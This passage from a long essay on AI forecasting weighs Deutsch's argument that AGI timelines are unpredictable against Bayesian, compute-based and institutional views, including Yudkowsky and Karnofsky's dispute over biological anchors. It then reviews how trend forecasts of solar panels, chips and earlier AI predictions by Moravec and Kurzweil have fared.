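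Brett Hall applies Deutsch's distinction to *AI 2027* in a long critique and regards the scenario as prophecy. His reading of Popper is strict and would also rule out most economic forecasts. The scenario does depend on its fictional AI company making breakthroughs in 2027. The breakthroughs it names are versions of ideas that researchers had already published, as Popper's argument would lead us to expect, since nobody can describe an idea that no one has had. *AI 2027* could still be right about the pace of progress. Hall's objection is strongest against the later part of the story, where AI systems discover things that no human has thought of, yet *AI 2027* still describes the consequences month by month.

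The conclusion in step 6 doesn't support a late date for AGI. In 2012 Deutsch found it plausible that only one idea was missing, because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, although their DNA differs very little. A commenter on LessWrong replied that chimpanzees may already have most of the necessary parts, so the last part could be small and still useless alone. Yet in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch guessed that people would be discussing AI rather than AGI "for a very long time yet". By his own argument, he has no more basis for this guess than Kokotajlo has for 2029.

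### Do such events have probabilities?

Deutsch also rejects forecasters' usual reply that they are only giving odds and don't claim to know the date. In a passage quoted in Zender's *The Unknowable Future*, he writes that "no good explanation" can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. He contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette, where a player knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each.

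Deutsch does accept probabilities that come from an explanation of a physical process. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand how asteroids move. By contrast, when the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, Deutsch said that we should "absolutely not" use such numbers to set priorities. He thinks the probability of drawing a particular card is a property of the pack, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how somebody feels about the cards.

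This argument is tied to a dispute about Bayesian epistemology, the theory that rational people hold beliefs with numerical degrees of confidence and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. One of Deutsch's arguments against it, quoted in *The worldview of David Deutsch*, is that scientists can't be looking for high probability in a theory. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero, yet together they are still the deepest knowledge of physics that anyone has.

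He also relies on a theorem that Popper and David Miller proved in the 1980s. Someone rolls a die, and your theory is that it shows a six. You learn that the number is even, so the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the theory into two claims which together amount to "it is a six". The first, "six or even", follows from what you have learned. The second, "six or odd", is the part that goes beyond it, and its probability has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. For any theory h and evidence e, the second part changes by

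−(1 − p(h | e)) × (1 − p(e)),

which is never positive. Deutsch concludes that evidence doesn't support what a theory says beyond the evidence. The arithmetic is correct, but a gambler who could bet on the six should still pay twice as much for the bet after hearing that the number is even. Popper and Miller's result depends on accepting "six or odd" as the part that matters, and a gambler has no reason to do so.

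One Bayesian reply to the problem of ideas nobody has thought of is Solomonoff induction, which a commenter raised in *Creative blocks*, another LessWrong thread about the Aeon essay. This mathematical scheme considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's starting weight for each extra binary digit in its length. In principle, it gave relativity a probability in 1894, although no physicist had conceived of it. But no computer can carry out the full calculation. To assign relativity a probability in practice, someone would have had to find the program that expresses it, which would have meant discovering relativity.

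A more modest reply, which works better, is that "AGI by 2040" has only two outcomes, and a forecaster can list both without knowing how anyone will build it. The probability the forecaster assigns can be a betting rate rather than a physical chance. Other people can check such rates over many forecasts by seeing whether events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in the dialogue with Deutsch, citing Philip Tetlock's research, in which people who put numbers on their expectations and kept adjusting them forecast better than pundits with big ideas.

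Deutsch answered that betting markets reward people for knowing something that others don't, and that he would put his own money on explanations. He then allowed that extrapolating a trend is "also a kind of explanatory knowledge", at least in some cases. This is a large concession because the dispute is then about which trends qualify. Pinker had said earlier in the conversation that in cases of spectacular ignorance people may just be picking numbers at random.

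Deutsch also objected to asking people for their probability that AI will cause human extinction. In his view, anyone who gives a figure above zero, even one in a million, has lost the argument, because the other side will call extinction infinitely bad and demand any sacrifice to prevent it. His objection is fair, but the problem comes from multiplying the probability by an infinite harm, and someone who refuses to do that can still give a probability.

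Deutsch is right that nobody can derive the probability of AGI by 2040 as an astronomer derives the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth. But the odds at which forecasters would bet can still be useful if those forecasters have a good record on similar questions. Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics and economics, often less than a year ahead, so his results don't establish such a record for events that depend on a discovery decades away.

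### Patel's objections

Patel, who also wrote a companion essay called "Contra David Deutsch on AI", mostly disputed the idea that creativity is all or nothing. This matters for forecasting because, if creativity comes in degrees, it might grow gradually as compute grows.

He began with differences between people. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, so they couldn't, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that for a group that large, the obstacle must be in the mind's software, which is what people have learned and what they want. Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in his brain prevents it, but he never will because he doesn't want it enough to learn it.

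Patel brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores still correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance. The trait could affect how parents treat a child at around age four, for example. This answer is weak by Deutsch's own standard that a good explanation is hard to vary, because an unspecified trait that works in an unspecified way could account for almost any correlation. Still, the twin studies don't refute universality, since two computers that can run all the same programs may run them at very different speeds.

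Patel's next example was a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without having seen any person or animal open the door that way. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat was following an extremely sophisticated program that evolution had put in its genes, and that this program would lead another cat to do the same thing. He compared the cat to a wolf running through a forest, which also meets patterns of trees that no wolf has seen before. He added that animals can't tell a story, which he considers the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. His answer about the cat is plausible, but he could give it about any clever behaviour. To make it testable, he would have to say beforehand what an animal or a program without creativity could never do.

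He came close to doing so when discussing money. Patel asked whether someone could train a neural network on financial history and have it make a trillion dollars. Deutsch thought that a trading program might make some profit from opportunities others had missed, and that its value would come from the programmer's idea of how to search. Patel answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had started almost blank, so the program itself seemed to have worked out how to win. Deutsch accepted that this was possible in chess "but not in the economy", where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. He said that an AGI could have such an idea but that no AI could. This claim is much easier to test against evidence than the one about the cat.

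Patel also asked why research productivity has fallen if knowledge can grow without limit. Deutsch blamed bad habits in academic life, which people could change. Without those habits, he said, physicists might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s. On this view, an economist who projects the decline forward assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in chip development, which academic culture can't easily explain, because progress there was fast and companies had strong reasons to fund radical ideas.

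### Evolution had no theory either

Deutsch claims in step 3 that nobody has a theory of creativity, and he assumes in step 5 that AGI has to wait for one. But evolution produced people without relying on any theory, so, as one of the LessWrong commenters remarked, we have "one case of it working".

Deutsch regards evolution as the only process other than thought that is known to create knowledge. In 2019 he considered whether programmers could make AGIs evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He objected on moral grounds, writing that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering along the way. When Patel suggested stopping the simulation as soon as general intelligence appeared, Deutsch replied that the creatures would already have been suffering for generations, with no clear moment when their suffering began to matter.

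That is a reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail. A long enough blind search could take the place of a theory, and more compute allows a longer search. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the compute needed, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. So evolution does refute the argument as a claim about what is possible.

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP doesn't give forecasters a reliable date, because it may be far too low. Anyone who wonders how minds evolved must live on a planet where they did, so our existence doesn't show that this was likely. If evolution produces people on only one in a trillion suitable planets, a simulation would need about a trillion times as much compute to have a good chance of producing them. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra assumed, this would add 30 years to the date, if growth could continue that long. The programmers would also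 have to build a world in which intelligence can evolve. Deutsch warns in *The Beginning of Infinity* that variation and selection in a computer don't guarantee new knowledge, because all the knowledge in the result may have come from the programmer.

Deutsch's account of how human creativity began creates another difficulty for him. He thinks evolution favoured our ancestors because they could copy complicated behaviour such as making fire, not because they innovated, which they hardly did for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, copying such behaviour requires guessing what the other person is trying to do, so selection for faithful imitation produced minds that could explain things. Developers also start by training language models to imitate what people have written. Deutsch said in 2019 that no AI could yet imitate in the relevant sense, and apes do copy one another's simpler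 skills without understanding them, so a language model might be doing the same on a vast scale. Researchers would have to examine what the models can do to find out, because the lack of a theory of creativity doesn't settle it.

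## Views that reject both compute-based dates and confidence that advanced AI is far off

Deutsch claims that nobody can work out from compute when AGI will arrive, and that it isn't close, but it is possible to accept either claim without the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts something like the first and rejects the second. He makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue with forecasters from 1988 onwards, ending with Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report.

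### Yudkowsky's missing graphs

The dialogue starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, based on the workings of the retina. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed, and strong AI would arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers did reach that speed, but strong AI did not arrive as he predicted.

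Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the first. Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will come eventually because people rarely lose knowledge, so the computing power required should fall over time while the power available rises, until there is enough. But nobody can say when that will happen without also having a graph of the power required.

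He illustrates this with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the smartest living person has an IQ of 190. That person could destroy the world in 15 years if doing so now takes an IQ of 200, or in 90 years if it takes 250. Even knowing the exact rate, we can't work out the date, because nobody knows what IQ it takes now.

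Cotra tried to estimate how much compute AGI would need by using biological anchors. Yudkowsky replied that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for one to be a guide to the other. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because researchers have measured how models improve with more compute and have no similar measurements for watts. Those measurements still don't show how much compute is enough for AGI.

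Yudkowsky's better argument is about Cotra's assumption that improved methods halve the compute needed every two to three years. If that were true, someone in 2006 could have matched any AI result of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 mostly didn't know how to turn more compute into better results. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the answers of 107 models. A researcher today might suggest training one larger model instead, but larger neural networks at that time either didn't help much or didn't work.

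Yudkowsky expected the same thing to happen again. He thought that if AGI took until 2040, developers would build it with a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use. He guessed that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop bringing worthwhile gains at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to name a year for AGI but admitted he behaved like someone whose median estimate was well before 2050. *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) mentions that he also gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

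### Open Philanthropy's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra didn't make. Her model estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI with roughly the methods of 2020. Karnofsky argued that somebody would probably have built one by then, either with those methods or more cheaply with new ones. New methods would therefore bring the date forward, and a forecaster could allow for them without knowing what they were. Karnofsky had already put this argument in the title of another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

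Cotra had said much the same in her report. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because a shortage of data or the need for testing could delay an affordable system. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates as late as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

Karnofsky's defence, like Epoch AI's, holds only if the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT-3's design probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

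In the dialogue, Yudkowsky questioned his own position by asking how Cotra's estimate could be both uninformative and predictably too late. He conceded the point and made two separate claims, that the method provided very little information and that his own view of AI suggested an earlier date. But he never set out a model behind that earlier date, and he had been wrong before, forecasting in 1999, as a teenager, that a self-improving AI would take off in 2020.

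Karnofsky also defended Moravec, who said in 1988 that AGI would come between 2010 and 2020. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, Karnofsky argued, Moravec will have done much better than the many people who thought it wasn't worth considering. He rejected Yudkowsky's suggestion that Cotra had merely obeyed "Platt's law", an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky's median was 40 years, and he knew several people who had read the same report and expected 15 or fewer. These differences are a good answer to Yudkowsky, but they also suggest that readers' dates depended heavily on their other beliefs.

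Five years later, neither man looks entirely right. Astral Codex Ten finds that there has been no change of method as large as Yudkowsky expected, and that the scaling laws have mostly held. His guess about GPT-4 looks wrong too, since developers are still making gains with some 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. But they have also added new kinds of training, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described.

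Yet Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. Her largest error turned out to be her estimate of how fast methods would improve, which he had mocked as the adjustable number that let the model arrive at 30 years. He wrote that a fairly small advance would wreck the calculation if it cut computing needs by half in less than two years. Epoch AI's data show a threefold improvement each year, which halves the computing power needed in less than eight months. So the calculation failed roughly as he had said it would, although the cause was researchers improving the existing method.

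He correctly predicted that some improvement would come, but he misjudged one of his own examples. This was mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only some parts of a network for each input. He said he didn't expect it to go anywhere, but it has since helped developers build models with trillions of parameters at a manageable cost.

### Trends that hold within a method

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, trust trends more than Yudkowsky does, but only while the method stays the same. In *From AGI to ASI*, they consider what might happen after AGI, which they define as a system at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. Their rough standard for such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts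 working on one problem for ten years.

They describe four paths from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time.

| Path | How AI would improve | What a forecaster has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More compute, more data, larger models | Past data to which a curve can be fitted |
| New methods | A different design or way of training | Very little until someone finds one |
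| Collectives | Many AGIs dividing up work, as a company does | Early studies of how groups of AI agents perform as they grow |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up research on AI | No earlier case to learn from |

Genewein and colleagues distinguish new methods from extensions of the present one. They count longer memory and learning that continues after training as extensions, and thousands of researchers are already working on these. A completely new architecture or training procedure would be a new method. They call predicting such changes and their effects "near impossible", but add that nobody should dismiss the possibility for that reason.

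Critics of both positions also explain why a trend might stop when a method reaches its limits. A program that tried every possibility would keep improving with more compute, but far too slowly to be useful. Practical systems search efficiently because they rely on assumptions, from their designers or training data, about which possibilities are worth trying. Those assumptions make learning faster but can exclude the best answers. Extra compute then brings smaller and smaller gains until someone changes the assumptions.

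Even so, a forecaster who can't foresee what will follow the present method can still estimate how the price of what AI already does will change. The paper conservatively estimates that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. The paper's examples of work that could become cheap in this way include finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The estimate assumes that people or AI systems will keep finding more efficient methods.

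A missing idea wouldn't necessarily block the other paths either. The paper discusses the possibility that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones, which is close to what Deutsch believes. If so, individual systems might stop improving at about human level, but developers could still run millions of them together. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, matching the increase in human researchers behind Moore's law. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

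This view is weak because people can often decide only afterwards whether a method has changed. When the reasoning models of 2024 appeared, the trend in AI's time horizon became steeper. Genewein and colleagues treat extra computation at the time of use as part of the present approach, so by their own classification the trend changed without a change of method. Moore's law, by contrast, continued through many changes in how engineers made chips. Anyone who attributes every broken trend to a new method and every unbroken one to the old method can never be proved wrong. To make the view useful, its holders would have to say beforehand which developments would count as a change of method.

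### When institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how people adopt AI than on when it will reach some level of ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society, but people adopt them through ordinary institutions, and where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention.

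Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place this position on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power more seriously than the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and rules do the opposite. Kapoor and his co-authors want more people to take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation to work on this.

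Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cut discovery to a single day, patients would still wait eight years, down from twelve. Someone who forecast the AI perfectly but ignored testing would be badly wrong about when the cure arrives. The researchers treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make testing faster.

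They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between performance on tasks with easily checked answers and performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result is a reason for caution about extrapolating from benchmark scores to research in general, but it is early, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

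One difficulty with the claim about institutions is that it relies on how slowly people adopted earlier technologies, none of which could reorganise a company. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated firms, with an AI chief executive that could in effect talk to every employee at once. If such firms worked, competition might remove some of the human delays. Some uses of AI also don't need anyone's approval. A hospital must wait for a regulator, but a criminal can use AI to break into its computers without waiting, and an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as it has trained them. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to be widely available, so they want resilience to accidents and attacks to be a central part of society's defences, rather than relying on slow adoption for safety.

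### From "unpredictable" to "distant"

On all three views, the lack of a reliable date for advanced AI is no reason to think it is far away. The claim that AGI won't arrive before 2050 is also a forecast, and rejecting the evidence for an earlier date isn't enough to support it.

A late forecast for AGI can be overconfident, though people often miss this because a late date sounds more modest. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character named Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong about AGI should spread their probability over more years, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky responds by asking about a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. That forecast is spread extremely widely, but it implies about a 99 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali considers overconfident.

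Uncertainty about when a missing idea will be found can leave a large chance that it is found soon. Suppose the yearly chance of finding it is constant, but we don't know whether it is 1, 5 or 10 percent. The chance of finding it within ten years is then about 10, 40 or 65 percent, which averages to 38 percent if we consider the three rates equally likely. The inputs are invented, and Deutsch would reject the whole exercise, but anyone who rejects it can't consistently call an early discovery improbable.

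Astral Codex Ten accuses many of Cotra's critics of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which means reasoning that because a forecast could be wrong, everything will be fine. The unpredictability of AGI does not justify Yudkowsky in predicting that it will arrive before 2050, or his opponents in predicting that it will arrive later.

The argument made by Deutsch's followers doesn't require confidence that AGI is far off, and Deutsch goes beyond it when he guesses that the wait will be long. When he says there is no sign that AGI is imminent, he relies on a different premise, that progress in AI isn't progress towards AGI. If he is right, better chatbots are not evidence that AGI is near or that it is far away. Brett Hall's charge that *AI 2027* is prophecy also counts against its dates but doesn't support later ones.

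Their answer to the worry that AGI will arrive early doesn't depend on the date. They think an AGI, as a universal explainer, could have no ideas beyond human understanding. Deutsch also argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that since nobody can foresee every problem, a society should become good at solving problems after they appear. Yudkowsky instead concludes from the same ignorance that we should have a policy that would still work with two years' warning or less.

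Deutsch's answer also applies only to AGI as he defines it. A program that can't create explanations might still find thousands of security flaws or do most office work, and many forecasters are trying to predict when systems of that kind will arrive. One could arrive next year even if Deutsch is right that nobody has begun to understand creativity.

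## How trend forecasts of earlier technologies have fared

Solar panels, memory chips and many industrial chemicals became much cheaper over several decades, through inventions that nobody could have described when prices started falling. If forecasters could have predicted the prices anyway, some technological progress is predictable without knowing the ideas behind it. Researchers have tested this by making forecasts from the data available at a past date and comparing them with what happened next.

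### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at)

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on aeroplane production. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far, instead of on the date:

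cost = B × x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, every doubling of total production cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage, usually because manufacturers learn from experience. Forecasters estimate that percentage from past data. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 8,000th unit, three doublings later, will cost about $51.

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if production grows at a constant rate. For example, if total production doubles every three years and the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, it falls 7 percent a year. But if production slowed so that doubling took six years, the cost would fall by less than 4 percent a year under Wright's law and still by 7 percent under Moore's.

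### Tests on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six formulas to the early part of each series and used them to forecast the later part, repeating this for different starting dates. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind because production of nearly every technology had grown roughly exponentially, as Sahal's argument requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and that the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

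A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast badly, because it was flexible enough to fit random variation in the data. Forecast accuracy varied much more between technologies than between the other five formulas.

We can roughly check one forecast by Nagy and colleagues. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put the cost for large solar farms at two-thirds of that, or 2.3 cents. *Battery Storage Costs Plummet to Record Lows in 2025* (2026) gives a benchmark of 3.9 cents for solar farms, or about 2.6 cents in 2009 dollars. The forecast was close after 16 years, but luck probably helped, since their range for 2030 was 0.4 to 11 cents.

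### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of materials raises the price one year, the next forecast starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the old trend line.

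Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks h years ahead. The expected squared error in y is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from small errors in estimating the drift. These errors matter more in longer-range forecasts and less when there is more past data.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, seemingly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a parameter, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. However, they chose that value using the same forecasts, so the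 match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

The table shows how much technologies differ. The last column is a simple calculation, 4K²/μ², which ignores θ and any error in the drift.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Yearly shock (K) | Years until the trend is twice the accumulated shocks |
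|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.83 | 4 |
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 | 1 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 0.15 | 9 |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 0.02 | 4 |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | 0.22 | 11 |

### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With a drift of −0.10, the median forecast for 2023 is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30

There were 33 years of past data, so h + h²/m is 10 + 100/33, or about 13.0. (With this much data the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is close to 1, and Farmer and Lafond leave it out.) Allowing for θ replaces 13.0 with

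[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × 13.0] / (1 + θ²) ≈ 23.5

The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore 0.15 × √23.5, or about 0.73. Multiplying and dividing the median by e^(1.96 × 0.73), or about 4.2, gives a 95 percent range for the price in 2023, from 7 cents to $1.26.

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that module costs have fallen by 20 percent a year since 2010. A steady annual fall of 20 percent from 2013 onwards would give a price of about 9 cents in 2023. The true price was probably somewhat higher, because prices fell especially fast before 2013. The outcome was thus well below the median but inside the range, though landing inside the range is not a very demanding test when the top is 17 times the bottom.

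Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth in solar energy production, without error bars. Solar then supplied about 0.22 percent of the world's energy and had been growing by 42.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would supply 20 percent by 2027. It won't reach that share, since in 2024 it supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and so a much smaller share of its energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. Growth that fast also has to slow eventually, because no source can supply more than all the world's energy.

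### Energy forecasts since 2022

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied Wright's law, with similar error estimates, to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The forecasts assume how much of each technology people will install over time and estimate its cost on that basis. If the world moves quickly to clean energy, the 95 percent range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

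They also examined 2,905 projections, published by nine teams of energy modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year and never reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. More recent projections have had the same problem. According to pv magazine, Vatankhah Ghadim et al. found in *Are we too pessimistic?* that current prices were already on a par with about half of the cost projections for 2050.

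Trend methods did better than this, but they also tended to underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgements with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

Four years is too short to judge forecasts that run to 2050, and results since 2022 are mixed. BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research firm, reported that solar and wind power became more expensive in 2025, partly because of supply problems. The cost of electricity from solar farms rose 6 percent, to $39 per megawatt-hour. Dardour and Zamora (2026) reported that the cost of large battery systems fell by nearly 30 percent that year, to about 95 percent below its 2010 level. One year of rising costs doesn't contradict the forecasts by Way and colleagues,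 because their method allows for such shocks. Solar prices also rose for a time in the mid-2000s.

The next decade will be a better test of trend forecasts for solar power. BloombergNEF expects the cost of solar electricity to fall by 30 percent by 2035, or about 3.5 percent a year. At the historical rate of roughly 10 percent a year, it would fall by about 65 percent. Either the experts are being too cautious again, or costs are starting to fall more slowly.

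### Moravec's forecasts

In his forecasts of AI, Hans Moravec extended a cost trend, as the energy forecasters did, but he also had to assume how much computing power a human-level machine would need.

Hans Moravec revised his 1988 estimate in a 1998 paper, "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?" He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, ten times his earlier figure. He extrapolated the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

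Moravec was right about the hardware. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that performs around 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. But owning one doesn't give anyone a machine with human abilities. His estimate covered the computation needed to run a mind, but not to train one. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training GPT-6 Astra would take about 300,000 years.

So he correctly forecast a price more than 20 years ahead, but that wasn't enough to date human-level AI.

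### Kurzweil's forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions, so his record is easier to score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 by extending exponential trends in computing and then judging how people would use the resulting technology.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A prediction passed if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. One review that Kurzweil commissioned had counted 102 of 108 predictions correct, and another 127 of 147.

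Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's score of 42 percent was impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific and he had made them ten years ahead. That is reasonable, but nobody else made the same 172 predictions in 1999, so we can't tell how many of them a well-informed person without Kurzweil's method would have got right. His predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers judged 105 predictions, and more than half of their verdicts were strongly negative.

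Kurzweil was also wrong about computing power. He expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars in 2019 to match the human brain, which he estimated performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Graphics cards at that price were at least a hundred times slower. He had assumed that growth would speed up, under a "law of accelerating returns" that he applied to biological evolution as well as technology.

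Armstrong and colleagues tested that law by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the Industrial Revolution, so the dates behind the law look accidental. It's much harder to think of a small change that would have stopped Moore's law while leaving modern civilisation intact.

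Kurzweil's best-known forecast is still open. He predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Many people thought this absurdly early, but several forecasters now expect AGI around then. If they are right, he will have been roughly correct about the most important event but wrong about most of the details leading up to it.

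### Other predictions of human-level AI

Moravec and Kurzweil are famous partly because they gave reasons that others could check. To see how people do in general, Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts. More than a third of the dated predictions, including those that had already failed, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made.

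This is good evidence against trusting a date that an expert predicts without explanation. It is weaker evidence about compute forecasts, since many of the 95 predictions relied on personal judgement instead of a measured trend.

Both optimists and sceptics have misjudged how AI would progress. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, were the leading experts of the time. They thought that ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer, and they were badly wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the early successes would give way to trouble with ambiguity and context, but he wrongly suggested that digital computers might be close to their limit.

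Armstrong and colleagues explain some of these failures by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that will reach its goal if people put in enough effort, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight means finding an unexpected idea, as in their example of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote. They thought most forecasts based on Moore's law treated AGI as grind without showing that it was.

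### Many small inventions or a few large ones

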